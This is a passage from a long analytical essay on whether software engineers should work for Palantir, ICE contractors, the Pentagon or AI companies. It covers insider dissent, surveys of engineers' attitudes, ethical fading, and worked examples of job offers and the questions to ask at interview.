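Defenders of the work cannot comfortably argue both that a refusal would obstruct an elected government and that somebody else would build the system anyway. ICE gave Palantir the contract for ImmigrationOS, its system for managing deportations, without competition, and stated that no other company could deliver it without unacceptable delays. If ICE was right, a refusal by Palantir would have obstructed the government, but Palantir's staff could not have said that another company would do the work. If ICE was exaggerating, a refusal would have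 obstructed very little.

Deferring to democracy also means deferring to its courts. By December 2025 federal judges had repeatedly ruled that the deportation campaign exceeded the administration's legal authority, while the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, blamed "activist judges" and said it had acted lawfully. An engineer can accept the voters' right to choose a strict policy and still refuse to help with what a court has forbidden. Voters also need information to correct a policy, and neither ICE nor Palantir would tell The Washington Post how many people ImmigrationOS tracks.

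Palantir has not always deferred to elected administrations. In a letter to Amnesty International, Palantir (2020) said it had "purposefully declined" contracts with ICE's deportation branch and with the border agency because of the risk of serious human rights violations. By July 2025, the company was telling Amnesty that it was "not an oversight authority" for the executive branch.

The company attributed its change of course partly to bipartisan public demand for stricter enforcement. Public opinion then shifted again, and by April 2026 half of Americans thought Trump's immigration actions were too aggressive, according to a Politico poll cited by Nusca (2026) in *Palantir staff reportedly question company's commitment to civil liberties*. In November Trump acknowledged overreach and Karp agreed with him, according to Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations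 went too far* (2026). An engineer who had deferred throughout would have contributed to a crackdown that both her president and her chief executive came to think was excessive.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

An engineer who works inside an organisation to limit harm needs some way to influence the people in charge. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can influence a failing organisation, which he called exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up). Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* notes that exit also ends a member's complicity in what the organisation does.

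Leaving can weaken the people who stay. Lowenstein (2025) recalls Hirschman's example of a public school in decline. Wealthier families move their children to private schools, and the school loses the parents whose complaints carried the most weight. Similarly, a police contractor's staff are less likely to object to wrongful arrests if everyone who cares about the problem has left.

A manager has more reason to listen to an engineer's objections if she might resign and losing her would harm the work. If the manager knows she will stay whatever happens, the manager can safely ignore them. She also loses this leverage once she resigns.

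In Hirschman's account, loyalty makes people put up with more before they leave an organisation. This gives them time to argue for improvements, but they can also stay too long. His example was the officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in their posts. Their colleagues treated them as the official dissenters. This let the dissenters feel they had done their duty and their colleagues feel they had heard both sides, but everyone knew in advance what the dissenters would say and could discount it. As the policy got worse, insiders found it easier to believe that only their presence prevented something worse.

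Some leaders are glad to see critics leave, and threatening to resign gives an engineer little leverage over them. Levine points out in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty* that a manager's life can get easier when troublesome people leave, and that a departure alone does not tell anyone why the person left. Karp's advice was "Don't work here" for staff who were unhappy about military contracts, as Gordon (2023) reports in *Palantir’s CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers*.

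People who cannot easily leave may still have some power. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, argues that having few chances to leave can push people to act together. The political theorist Brian Barry objected that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, since a person can leave noisily or stay and say nothing. An engineer who stays and says nothing cannot claim to be limiting harm by arguing for change.

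She can roughly estimate how much influence would justify staying. Suppose staying adds 10 units of harm a year on average, as in the earlier example of an equally harmful replacement. If she is pressing for a safeguard that would prevent 200 units, she needs a better than 5 per cent chance of winning it that year. After three years of asking without success, she should probably lower her estimate of that chance.

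### Dirty hands

Someone who stays to limit harm may have to do some of it herself. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Michael Walzer imagined a political leader whose forces have captured a rebel who knows where his allies have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the city. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thought that such a choice could be right and still be a real wrong, so a good leader would be guilty and know it. He called this the problem of dirty hands. A utilitarian would reply that someone who has done the best thing available is not guilty.

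An engineer might write a program that ranks people for deportation because her version puts violent offenders first and a colleague's would not. If Walzer is right, she may be justified in writing it but should still feel some guilt. Walzer admired the assassins in a play by Albert Camus, who accept execution for killing. The engineer need not make that sacrifice, but she should at least be honest about her part and willing to risk something to get the safeguards she stayed for. Otherwise, feeling guilty may only make it easier for her to continue.

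The engineer also has much less power than Walzer's leader, who can order the act he thinks will save lives. She does her share of the wrong first and then has to hope that someone senior will accept the limit she wanted in return.

### What Palantir's safeguards can stop

Palantir is a good test of whether insiders can limit harm, because its founders said they had designed the product to do so. They set up a privacy and civil liberties team in the company's early years. Palantir says the team trains client-facing engineers to recognise and report human rights and privacy problems.

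Palantir's software lets an administrator set permissions according to a person's job, limit which individual records that person can open, and mark some data as sensitive. An audit log records what each user does. Lonsdale wrote that the founders wanted logs nobody could delete, so that senior officials could "watch the watchers", though he had left by then and could only hope the logs were still in place. He also argued that if Palantir refused to serve ICE, the agency would continue to exist and would spend more on a system with weaker protections.

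These controls can catch an officer who looks up a former girlfriend, but they are much less useful against the agency itself, because the agency decides who gets access and, as Lonsdale acknowledged, can change the rules. For example, ICE uses a Palantir app called ELITE to find people to deport. According to Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, ICE let newly hired deportation officers use the app before they had passed background checks. Access controls could have kept them out if ICE had wanted that. In 2025 Palantir had told its staff that it was helping ICE update its privacy assessments, but Loftus reports that the government, which was responsible for publishing the assessment the law required for ELITE, never did so.

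The digital rights group EFF disputes Palantir's account of how ICE uses the ELITE app. Palantir says ELITE finds likely addresses for particular people, such as those with a final deportation order. EFF cites sworn testimony from Oregon that agents used it to decide where to carry out sweeps, and a leaked guide with instructions for turning off the filters and displaying every target in a dataset. Filters that users can turn off are only a weak safeguard. In March, Palantir (2026) defended its approach to human rights as centred on "the Need to Engage". In October, Chen (2026), in *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*, described a use that few of the privacy team's early members probably wanted.

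### Whether Palantir stayed out of deportations

The contracts support Qureshi's statement that Palantir stopped working for ICE's deportation branch during Trump's first term. Palantir told Amnesty in 2020 that it had no contract with that branch, and The Washington Post confirms that the company limited its ICE contracts to the investigative branch.

The software was harder to confine. In its privacy assessment of Palantir's case management system, DHS (2016) listed deportation staff among the people with access. Palantir replied that the government's assessments were imprecise and sometimes wrong, and that it was trying to get them corrected. But Biometric Update describes 2019 emails in which ICE staff worried that the system had begun to hold some of the deportation branch's files.

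The investigators also made immigration arrests. Amnesty International's *Failing to Do Right* (2020) found that they had used FALCON to plan workplace raids in Mississippi in August 2019, in which ICE arrested nearly 700 people. Palantir answered that such arrests were a small part of the branch's work. In 2018 the branch made 1,525 immigration arrests, 3.5 per cent of its 44,069 total, and arrested 3,191 child predators. Amnesty International replied that a company can contribute to severe harm even when few people suffer it. Both points are fair, but the raids show that contracting only with the investigators could not keep Palantir's software out of immigration enforcement.

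Qureshi's statement is therefore accurate about Palantir's contracts but gives too favorable a picture of how the software was used. It also went out of date within a year, when Palantir took on ImmigrationOS. ExecutiveGov reports that the September 2025 renewal notice for that contract named the deportation branch as the system's user.

The earlier refusal still had some value, because for several years Palantir did not build tools specifically for deportation officers. But executives had set that limit and could remove it. Staff who asked for more had little success. *The war inside Palantir* (Dwoskin and MacMillan, 2019) reports that more than 200 signed a letter to Karp about ICE. In August 2019 more than 60 petitioned the company to give its ICE profits to charity, and Pulse Nigeria reports that Palantir renewed an ICE contract the same month.

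### The dispute among Palantir's staff

The Palantir wiki page that 404 Media published gives the company's reasons for expanding its work for ICE in 2025. Palantir expected better data to help ICE concentrate on serious criminals and to stop agencies from duplicating each other's work. Its software would update a person's record with changes in their favour as well as changes against them. Palantir also told staff that many risks "will not be within our means to address", and that doing the work meant accepting them.

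In May 2025, thirteen former Palantir employees, including software engineers, managers and a former member of the privacy team, publicly condemned the company's work. They wrote in a letter that the principles they had joined for "have now been violated", and that they hoped other technology workers would speak out too. Palantir did not respond to NPR, which broke the story. The number of signatures, though small beside a workforce of about 4,000, is a poor measure of how many agreed, because the company asks most people who leave to sign non-disparagement agreements and many still own its shares.

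Brianna Katherine Martin, a government strategist at Palantir, resigned the same month over the expansion of its work with ICE. She wrote that for most of her time there she had found the company's handling of its power "refreshing, transparent, and conscionable". By December, some of her former colleagues were discussing whether the company should end the contract if ICE acted outside the law.

The dispute grew after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in Minneapolis in January 2026. One employee wrote that "ICE are the bad guys", according to Futurism. In April WIRED published an account of the dissent, based on internal messages and interviews. A former employee said that staff were supposed to prevent abuses but now seemed to be enabling them.

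WIRED also obtained a recording of an internal meeting in February, which Techdirt's *Palantir Workers Are Finally Noticing The Skulls On Their Caps* quotes. Two team leads had arranged the discussion without telling the head of the privacy team. Employees asked whether ICE agents could delete audit logs or build harmful tools without Palantir's help. A member of the privacy team who had worked on the ICE contract answered that "a sufficiently malicious customer" was basically impossible to prevent. He or she said the company could only use audits to prove what had happened, then take legal action if the client had broken its contract. One employee on the call added that Karp "really wants to do this" and that attempts to redirect him had been "largely unsuccessful".

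Audits can expose an individual officer's misconduct, so Techdirt is too harsh in concluding that the privacy team is for show. But the recording damages the larger case for working inside, because it comes from people whose job was to limit the harm.

Palantir's spokesperson told WIRED that the company takes pride in "a culture of fierce internal dialogue and even disagreement". Tangermann's *Palantir's Employees Are in Crisis* also quotes an internal post saying that the ICE contract lets Palantir help with "mitigating risks while enabling targeted outcomes". Around the same time, the company began deleting messages in at least one internal channel after seven days. Karp had earlier said he had "pulled things" when he believed clients were breaking the company's code of conduct, but that the immigration software did not break it. None of these replies includes an example of a harmful use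 by ICE that the safeguards prevented. Palantir may know of some and be unable to discuss them, but outsiders cannot then give it credit for them.

Karp had far more influence than anyone on the privacy team. In November he agreed that the crackdown had gone too far and said he had been telling people so "in private", according to Raw Story. He had publicly defended the president's immigration policies while his company built the software. His private objections may have softened something, but nobody outside those conversations can tell.

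### Insiders who changed a system

Insiders have sometimes done better. In March 2004 lawyers at the US Justice Department concluded that part of a secret NSA surveillance programme lacked an adequate legal basis. James Comey, who was acting as attorney general while John Ashcroft was in hospital, refused to certify it. President George W. Bush renewed the programme anyway. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several colleagues then prepared to resign, and Bush gave way. Later that month the NSA stopped the bulk collection of Americans' internet metadata, the records of who contacts whom online.

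Their objection carried weight because their threat to resign was believable and would have hurt the White House if carried out. The White House wanted Comey's signature, and a mass resignation in an election year would have exposed a secret programme to public questions. The objection was also specific enough for Bush to satisfy it. But in July a secret court approved the same kind of collection under a different legal authority, and it resumed.

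A change to a form had more visible results in Oakland, California. The Stanford psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt and her colleagues were not police employees, but they worked closely with the department and analysed its records and body-camera footage. The department added a question to the form officers complete after each stop, asking whether intelligence had led them to make it. Officers made about 32,000 stops in 2017 and about 19,000 the next year, a fall of roughly 40 per cent. Stops of African Americans fell by 43 per cent, and crime continued to fall. The question was not the only cause of the drop in stops, because commanders were also telling officers to make fewer stops that had little to do with crime.

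The Oakland reformers had advantages that Palantir's privacy team lacked. Commanders wanted fewer pointless stops, so the reformers didn't have to persuade an unwilling chief executive. The question made officers account for each stop, and anyone with the figures could measure the results. The department was also bound by a 2003 federal court settlement, reached after residents accused a group of officers of beating them and planting evidence. An independent monitor reported to the judge on whether the department was complying.

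## What engineers say, what they choose and how they justify it

In two American surveys from 2020 and 2021, most respondents did not object to military work, though protests at Google and Palantir can give the impression that most engineers do. But response rates were very low, and people do not always apply for the jobs their stated views would suggest.

### Surveys of working engineers

In the spring of 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies and received 160 replies, a response rate of 4 per cent (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020, *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*). Of the respondents, 38 per cent felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon. FedScoop reports that 39 per cent were neutral and 24 per cent negative.

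CSET's later summary dates the survey to 2019 and gives 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4 per cent, which would mean about 11,700 invitations. It does not explain why it differs from the original report, which is the better source because it describes its method in detail.

In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read about one of five Pentagon contracts that their employer might bid for. Two were for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief, two were for augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle, and one was for the department's back office. Between 81 and 86 per cent were willing to work on disaster relief, but only 42 per cent (8 of 19) on the headsets for American troops. Even if the sample were perfectly random, the true share for those headsets could easily be anywhere from 23 to 64 per cent. Respondents also preferred disaster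 relief to back-office software, so they may have wanted to do some good as well as avoid harm, or they may have found office software dull.

Respondents who read about the headsets most often said they would avoid working on the project. Very few in any group said they would resign or speak out publicly, so a manager who counts only petitions would miss most of this reluctance.

Other answers suggest that engineers know less about their own work than they think. Almost all said they regularly considered the consequences of the technology they built, but only 17 per cent always knew who was funding it. More than three quarters trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, while only a minority trusted American technology companies in general. Some may well have chosen better employers than average, but an engineer who trusts her own company and distrusts the industry should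 ask what evidence she has that her company is different.

The research organisation RAND ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021, and published the results in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The 1,178 respondents were staff at Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments. According to CSET, 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Many also worried about AI that recommends lethal force and leaves the decision to a human. But respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, such as shooting down unmanned weapons and auditing accounts.

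ExecutiveGov reports that nearly 90 per cent of respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. At least 60 per cent must therefore have accepted force for that purpose while disliking unsupervised lethal AI.

RAND's response rate was only about 1 per cent. A survey with a low response rate can still be accurate, unless the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,600 of the 4,000 people CSET contacted disliked military work, and 2.5 per cent of them replied, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. CSET would have received 40 negative answers out of 160, or 25 per cent, when the true figure was 40 per cent. If opponents had instead been twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a true figure of about 14 per cent would have produced the same result. CSET left national security out of some invitations, and this made no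 clear difference to the response rate. That is mildly reassuring, but Aiken and colleagues still call their results only a first step. RAND's larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct for differences between those who reply and those who don't.

Both surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the war in Gaza and the arrival of language models on classified networks, any of which could have changed engineers' minds in either direction.

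### What computer science students say and do

A more recent survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States where they had applied for jobs as well as what they believed. To avoid prompting virtuous answers, the researchers told respondents that the survey was about job preferences, and asked about particular ethical issues only after asking where they had applied. Respondents ranked seven considerations from most to least important.

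| Consideration | Average rank (1 is most important) |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Social and ethical concerns | 5.01 |
| Anything else the respondent named | 6.49 |

Ethics came last of the six listed considerations, but this does not prove that students are indifferent to it. A student who would never work for an arms maker may still rank pay first when choosing among the jobs she would accept.

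Eighty final-year students and recent graduates answered a question about the military use of their work. Thirty-eight had no concern. Eighteen had a slight concern and would avoid teams that supply the military directly, while 14 had a concern and would also avoid teams that might supply it indirectly. Ten had a strong concern and would not apply to any company with military contracts. Fifty-eight per cent of men had no concern, compared with 30 per cent of other respondents.

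More than half of the final-year students and recent graduates had applied to Amazon, and similar shares had applied to Microsoft and to Google's parent company, Alphabet. All three have military contracts. Abdalla and colleagues do not report how many of the students with concerns about military use were among these applicants. Twelve applicants with such concerns answered a follow-up question about whether they had known of the military work the survey described. Three had known about all of it, three about some of it, and six about none. Half of this tiny group had not set their principles aside when they applied, because they did not know there was a conflict.

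The survey also covered exploitative working conditions, environmental damage, invasion of privacy and harm to mental health. Across all five issues, 55 per cent of the concerned students who had applied to a company involved said that learning about its conduct made them less likely to apply. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that most students with concerns will apply anyway. The evidence on military work is limited because it comes from only twelve people. A student with a slight concern can also apply to a team that builds maps without contradicting anything she said.

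Students also seemed to underestimate how many of their peers shared their worries. Thirty per cent had a concern or strong concern about military use, but respondents guessed that only 17 per cent of job-seeking graduates did. People with such worries may keep quiet for fear of harming their careers, which would hide how common the worries are. Or the guesses may have been right, because people who volunteer for unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than their classmates. An engineer who believes that nobody on her team shares her doubts can check by asking a few colleagues.

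Nearly all the students came from universities that taught some computing ethics. But Fiesler, Garrett and Beard (2020), cited in the study, found no mention of military applications in any of the course outlines they examined.

### Reasons and excuses

Many students said they needed work too badly to be choosy. One said they would "take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". Real need is a good excuse, and under Lepora and Goodin's formula it lowers blame because the person acts less freely. Canadians were more likely to write about being desperate for work, while Americans more often mentioned pay and career progress.

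Others justified the work by saying that somebody else would do it. Students also commonly said that their own team was far removed from the use they disliked. One student would have felt differently if the companies had "directly developed arms". Drawing the line there is selective refusal, which works only if the team's product really is separate from that use.

Some students thought that every large company eventually does something objectionable. Others left the responsibility to managers or legislators. Among those who said the information would not change their decision, about a fifth admitted that salary and prestige mattered more. One American student wrote that applying depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me".

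Several students felt no conflict about working for the military. One wrote that "it would be an honor to serve my country through my work". Abdalla and colleagues link such views to Hollywood films and military flyovers at sports matches. They may be right, but campus culture could just as easily explain opposition to the military, and the origin of a belief does not show that it is false.

An engineer can test her reason for taking a job by asking whether she would decide differently if it were untrue. If she says somebody else would take the job, she can ask whether she would turn it down on learning that the post would stay empty. If she says she needs the money, she can ask whether she would leave for a similar offer from a hospital. If not, something else is driving her decision. The same test works for refusals. An engineer who refuses because the software is unreliable can ask whether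 she would accept the work if it were reliable.

### Who takes work they think is wrong

If some people avoid work they consider immoral, employers may have to pay more for it and may end up with staff who mind it less. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, looked for both effects. They asked people in Switzerland to rate industries from very moral to very immoral, and compared the ratings with wages between 2010 and 2016. Weapons manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and lending were among the industries rated poorly. After allowing for differences such as age, experience and industry size, hourly pay was 7 to 15 per cent higher for each increase of one standard deviation in perceived immorality, which is a typical difference between industries. But industries seen as immoral may also pay more for reasons the data did not capture.

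The researchers therefore created labour markets in a laboratory, where they could change the morality of a job and keep everything else the same. First, 240 participants played a game in which they could earn more by lying about the roll of a die, though lying could harm another person and reduce a UNICEF donation for malaria treatment. Sixty-six lied for gain. Then, over 15 rounds, participants named the wage they would accept for advising a stranger. In some markets the job was to recommend a good option. In others it was to recommend the one harmful option out of ten and claim that it was the best, which could lose the stranger money and prevent a donation to UNICEF for a child's treatment.

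Liars and non-liars were equally keen on the honest job. The dishonest job paid about 2.60 Swiss francs more per round, and liars offered to do it 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for non-liars. This gap did not close as people gained experience.

Non-liars might have stayed out to reduce the number of harmful recommendations. A second experiment, with 354 people, removed that motive by having a computer do any of the four jobs in each round that people would not take. A hired worker chose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans, and moved 0.60 francs from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disliked. Workers could give up 0.20 francs of their own to reduce the transfer to 0.40, but the computer always moved the full amount.

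Refusing could not reduce the number of jobs done, while taking one and paying the 0.20 francs would limit the harm, so someone who cared only about results had good reason to apply. But non-liars applied 79 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for liars. Many people evidently dislike doing such work themselves, as Williams's George did, even when refusing would not stop it from being done.

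The workers behaved better than Schneider and colleagues had predicted. Those who took the harmful job paid to limit the damage about 34 per cent of the time. In a parallel market, where the job was to move money to the gun-safety charity, workers paid to increase the benefit only 17 per cent of the time. The harmful job's higher wages seem to explain part of the difference. Workers may also have been trying to ease their consciences, though the experiment did not test this.

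This gives some support to the case for working inside. Across both kinds of job, non-liars paid for the better outcome 40 per cent of the time and liars 16 per cent, so the people more likely to limit harm were also more likely to stay away. But in the experiment, a worker who paid 0.20 francs was certain to reduce the harm. Palantir's privacy team had no such guarantee, because its client could change the rules.

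The stakes were also small, and lying about a die is weak evidence of a person's views on war. Someone who joins an air force because she thinks defending her country is honourable does not fit the pattern, since she has no reluctance to overcome. The findings apply better to an engineer who already thinks the work is wrong and notices that the salary is making it easier to accept.

### Ethical fading

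People can also stop noticing that they face a moral choice, a kind of self-deception that Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) describe in *Ethical Fading*. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, explain how people can do this and still think well of themselves. Before a decision, people predict their behaviour by thinking about the kind of person they ought to be. When they choose, they ask what makes sense for them now, and afterwards they remember behaving better than they did.

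A student might be sure she will never help to build a weapon. Four years later, her manager asks her to cut the delay in a drone's video system from two seconds to half a second. She thinks about the delay and the deadline, and hardly at all about the drone. When a friend asks about her job, she says she works on video compression.

Rees and colleagues give the example of traders who recommended Bernard Madoff's fraudulent fund despite knowing that its steady returns were statistically impossible. One recalled, "You'd stop yourself from wondering."

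The way a choice is presented can hide its moral side. The law firm Cooley's *Ethical Fading* quotes an account of an experiment in which people who might be fined for breaking an agreement cheated more than people who faced no penalty. The possibility of a fine made them see the decision as a financial calculation instead of an ethical question. Similarly, a team might stop asking whether a surveillance project is right once the company's lawyers approve it.

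Fading is hard to prove, because people who experience it cannot report it at the time. Rees and colleagues offer it to explain why people in bargaining experiments lied more to win $100 than $1, but ordinary greed could explain that too. Their better evidence is that people trying to avoid a loss lied more than people pursuing a gain, but only under time pressure, which suggests they were reacting without much thought.

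Tenbrunsel and Messick identify four things that make self-deception easier: euphemisms, a series of small steps, mistakes about what causes what, and seeing a situation only from one's own position. They think ethics training that ignores these does little good. These four factors, together with the later research, suggest signs an engineer can watch for in her own work.

- She describes the work in words that leave out what happens to people. Palantir's internal phrase "enabling targeted outcomes" is easier to write than "finding people to deport". Loaded words can also stop people thinking, as "murderous American war machine" does.
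- She has agreed to a string of small changes and would have refused the whole lot if somebody had proposed them on her first day. A note from that day about what she expected to build is more reliable than her memory.
- She has stopped asking questions whose answers she might not like, such as who receives the output.
- She says the commander or the client causes the harm, but takes some of the credit when the same software saves lives.
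- Everyone the team discusses is a user or a customer, and nobody mentions the people the system will watch or target.
- She is deciding in a hurry, or mainly to avoid losing something, such as a visa or a bonus. Even one extra day may help.

None of these signs shows that the work is wrong. An engineer may describe a missile's purpose plainly, think about the people it could kill, and still decide that her country needs it. Refusing the work doesn't prevent fading either. Someone who turns down a job on air defences may think so much about avoiding complicity that she forgets the people those defences would protect from missiles.

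## Deciding on an offer and setting conditions

Ruth and Imran are American software engineers who have each received the same three job offers. The engineers and offers are invented, but most of the details come from real job notices and contracts. Ruth judges a job by what would change if she took it. Imran considers what he would be taking part in, and he would not build something he thought was wrong just because someone else would otherwise build it. Both think their country needs an army and has a right to control its borders.

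### Supply software for the Pentagon

The first offer comes through War Force, a recruitment scheme that the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in June 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours* reports that the scheme aims to hire hundreds of engineers, on top of the wider Tech Force scheme's target of 1,000 for the whole government. OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance* describes engineers working "down to the unit level" to ensure "a more lethal United States military". Terrill gives the starting salary as $125,776. Ruth and Imran would write software that predicts which vehicles and aircraft will break down and orders the parts.

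An engineer offered a job building software for ordering spare parts may know that mechanics and supply officers would use it, but not which units it would serve or how long she would stay on the project. Under the War Force notice on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, duties "may differ by hiring agency", and the agency can extend the term from two years to four. LawAI's *US Tech Force* explains that agency leaders choose the projects, so she could spend her second year on something else.

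As with any military logistics, the main moral question is whether the army's wars are justified. The effect of refusing depends on when the engineer refuses. Reuters' *Trump's AI hiring campaign draws interest from 25,000 hopefuls* (2025) reports that about 25,000 people had expressed interest in Tech Force's first 1,000 places by December 2025. Eleven months later, only about 500 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials have complained of slow onboarding and rules that favour veterans, which suggests that the delay comes more from procedure than from a lack of willing people.

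An engineer who never applies changes almost nothing, but one who withdraws after months of interviews and vetting leaves a post unfilled. Suppose the project lasts 24 months and the office has a 90 per cent chance of replacing her, with the replacement taking six months to start. On average the office gets 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 months of work, 7.8 fewer than if she had taken the job.

Ruth accepts the offer because she thinks an army with working vehicles deters attacks and loses fewer soldiers. She would change her mind if she learned that the office usually moved its engineers to targeting projects within a year. Imran declines because he thinks the American air strikes on Iran in 2026 were unjust, and he does not want to keep the aircraft flying. He would accept if the office confirmed that the software served only air-defence and medical units.

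In this post, Ruth would have some influence over design but very little over policy. Tech Force teams are supposed to report directly to agency heads or their deputies, which is unusually close to the top. But the Pentagon's AI office recruits heavily through War Force, and the Department of War's *Build with us* says the office wants builders who care about "shipped capability, not policy decks". Ruth could probably get the program to show how uncertain its predictions are, but she should not expect a say in where the aircraft fly.

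### Linking records for ICE

The second offer is from an ICE contractor. In a similar job on Resume-Library's *AI Automation engineer Data Analyst* page, the engineer turns database records into "actionable enforcement packages for ICE Officers". The aim is to shorten the list of people who have open deportation cases but are not in detention.

A record-linking program compares names, birth dates and addresses across databases and links records that appear to belong to the same person. If it misses a link, an officer may not see that a judge has granted someone asylum. If it makes a false link, an officer may arrest one person because of another's file.

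The Home Office's *Lead Data Engineer, Data Services and Analytics* notice offers £62,109 to £68,100 a year for comparable work in Britain, where false links between records have already caused trouble. Officials call the problem "merged identity", which Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Southwark asks about errors in immigration data systems* (2024) explains as one identity built from the data of two or more people. A minister said it affected only about 0.02 per cent of records, which came to around 46,000, according to Parallel Parliament's *Immigration* (2024). Biometric Update's *UK struggles with biometric border crossing software* cites leaked documents that put the number of people affected above 76,000. Some of them could not prove their right to work, rent a home or get state-funded medical treatment.

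Good links also help immigrants. An applicant waits less if the official can see the whole case at once. The Home Office's *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025) presents its new system as a way to make applications quicker and easier.

Ruth and Imran cannot know what data the program will use in a year. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) described ICE's use of Medicaid data in ELITE, Palantir's deportation app. In August, *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reported a plan to add commercial data to a Palantir system. In October, *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* (Kimery, 2026) reported plans to move voter data into ELITE. Court records from Maine show how ICE's files on people can also be used in border screening, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir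 records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026).

To estimate what refusing would change, suppose ICE staff now assemble 2,000 packages a month by hand, and 2 per cent of them, or 40, name the wrong person. The software would raise output to 10,000 a month. An average engineer's version would name the wrong person in 0.5 per cent of packages, and a version built by Ruth or Imran, who are unusually careful, would do so in 0.3 per cent. If they refuse, there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else builds the software and a 10 per cent chance that staff carry on by hand.

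| Choice | Packages a month, on average | Packages naming the wrong person |
|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 10,000 | 30 |
| Refuse it | 9,200 | 49 |

Imran and Ruth both believe that taking the job would add 800 packages a month and prevent 19 mistakes. Imran accepts because he thinks Congress has the right to decide who stays in the country. He sees the extra packages as legitimate enforcement of the law, and the 19 prevented mistakes as people spared a wrongful arrest. Ruth declines because she expects most of the 800 packages to be about settled people whose families would suffer badly.

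If Ruth learned that ICE was certain to get the software anyway, taking the job would add no packages and prevent 20 mistakes, so by her own standard she ought to accept. The evidence on whether ICE would get it anyway is mixed. ICE can choose between suppliers for some systems, and in September it gave a contested surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters, as FedScoop's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (2026) reports. But it cancelled a competition for its visa vetting system and chose Palantir's software, according to Kimery's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (2026). Neither decision shows how many people want this post. Imran would withdraw if the packages included people who had only watched or filmed immigration agents.

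By setting the threshold for a match, this engineer would help decide how many people ICE wrongly pursues. Five ICE officials told Loftus that ELITE is standard on every deportation officer's phone, so small design choices can affect the whole workforce. But the engineer would not choose the data or the arrest priorities.

### Improving a general AI model

The third offer is from a company, much like Google, that sells one AI model to schools, hospitals and the Pentagon. The military runs the model on classified networks and may use it for any lawful purpose, but the company cannot see how it is used there. Ruth and Imran would improve the model's reasoning. They could read the published terms and study the civilian uses, but they could not find out whether an improvement had helped someone plan a hospital's supplies or choose a target.

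An engineer who helps build a model for many customers would contribute a little to each of them. Suppose a good one would bring the next model forward by ten days, and the company has an 80 per cent chance of hiring someone equally good instead. Refusing the job would delay the model by an average of two days for hospitals as well as the Pentagon, which could use a competitor's model in the meantime.

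Ruth accepts, because two days' delay would protect hardly anyone and she expects the civilian benefits to be large. She would reconsider if her team started testing the model on military tasks, since her work would then help one customer much more than the others. Imran declines because he would have no idea what he was contributing to, though he can accept a small share in a project he understands. He would take the job if an independent inspector could examine the classified uses and the company could cut off a customer that broke the terms.

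The engineer can influence how the model behaves, such as how readily it expresses uncertainty, and that behavior may carry over to military use. But she has no control over the contract, and under a safety-filter clause like Google's, a manager could ask her to remove a filter she was proud of building.

### What to ask at interview

An interviewer is more likely to give a useful answer about something that has happened than about the company's values. These questions suit most of the jobs:

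- What will I work on for the first six months, and who can change that?
- When did someone on this team last turn down a task or ask to move, and what happened to them?
- What was the last serious mistake the software made, and how did you find out?
- Who approves a new data source or a new customer for this product?
- What won't I be allowed to know, even after I have a clearance?
- Could I speak to someone who has left the team?

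People give evasive answers because they don't know, aren't allowed to say or would rather not. A recruiter often knows little about the project, so the engineer should ask who does. "I can't discuss that, but your team lead can once you have your clearance" is a reasonable answer from an intelligence contractor, because she then knows when she will find out. "We comply with all applicable laws" is a poor answer to the question about mistakes, because a lawful system can still send officers to the wrong house.

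An engineer can't conclude much from one vague answer from a recruiter. But if her future manager cannot describe a single mistake or refusal, either the team does not keep track of them or people do not feel free to mention them. Either way, she should expect little help if she later objects. She should also be wary of a manager who agrees to everything, since promises made that easily may be forgotten by the time she needs them.

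### What an employer will put in writing

A company can fairly easily name an engineer's first project in the offer letter. It may also agree that she can decline a transfer to a named client, such as ICE or a weapons programme, without being marked down in a performance review. She can ask for the name of someone outside her chain of command who will take reports of problems. These promises are easy for the company to keep if it has other work for her, so she is most likely to get them from a large employer that wants her badly, before she signs.

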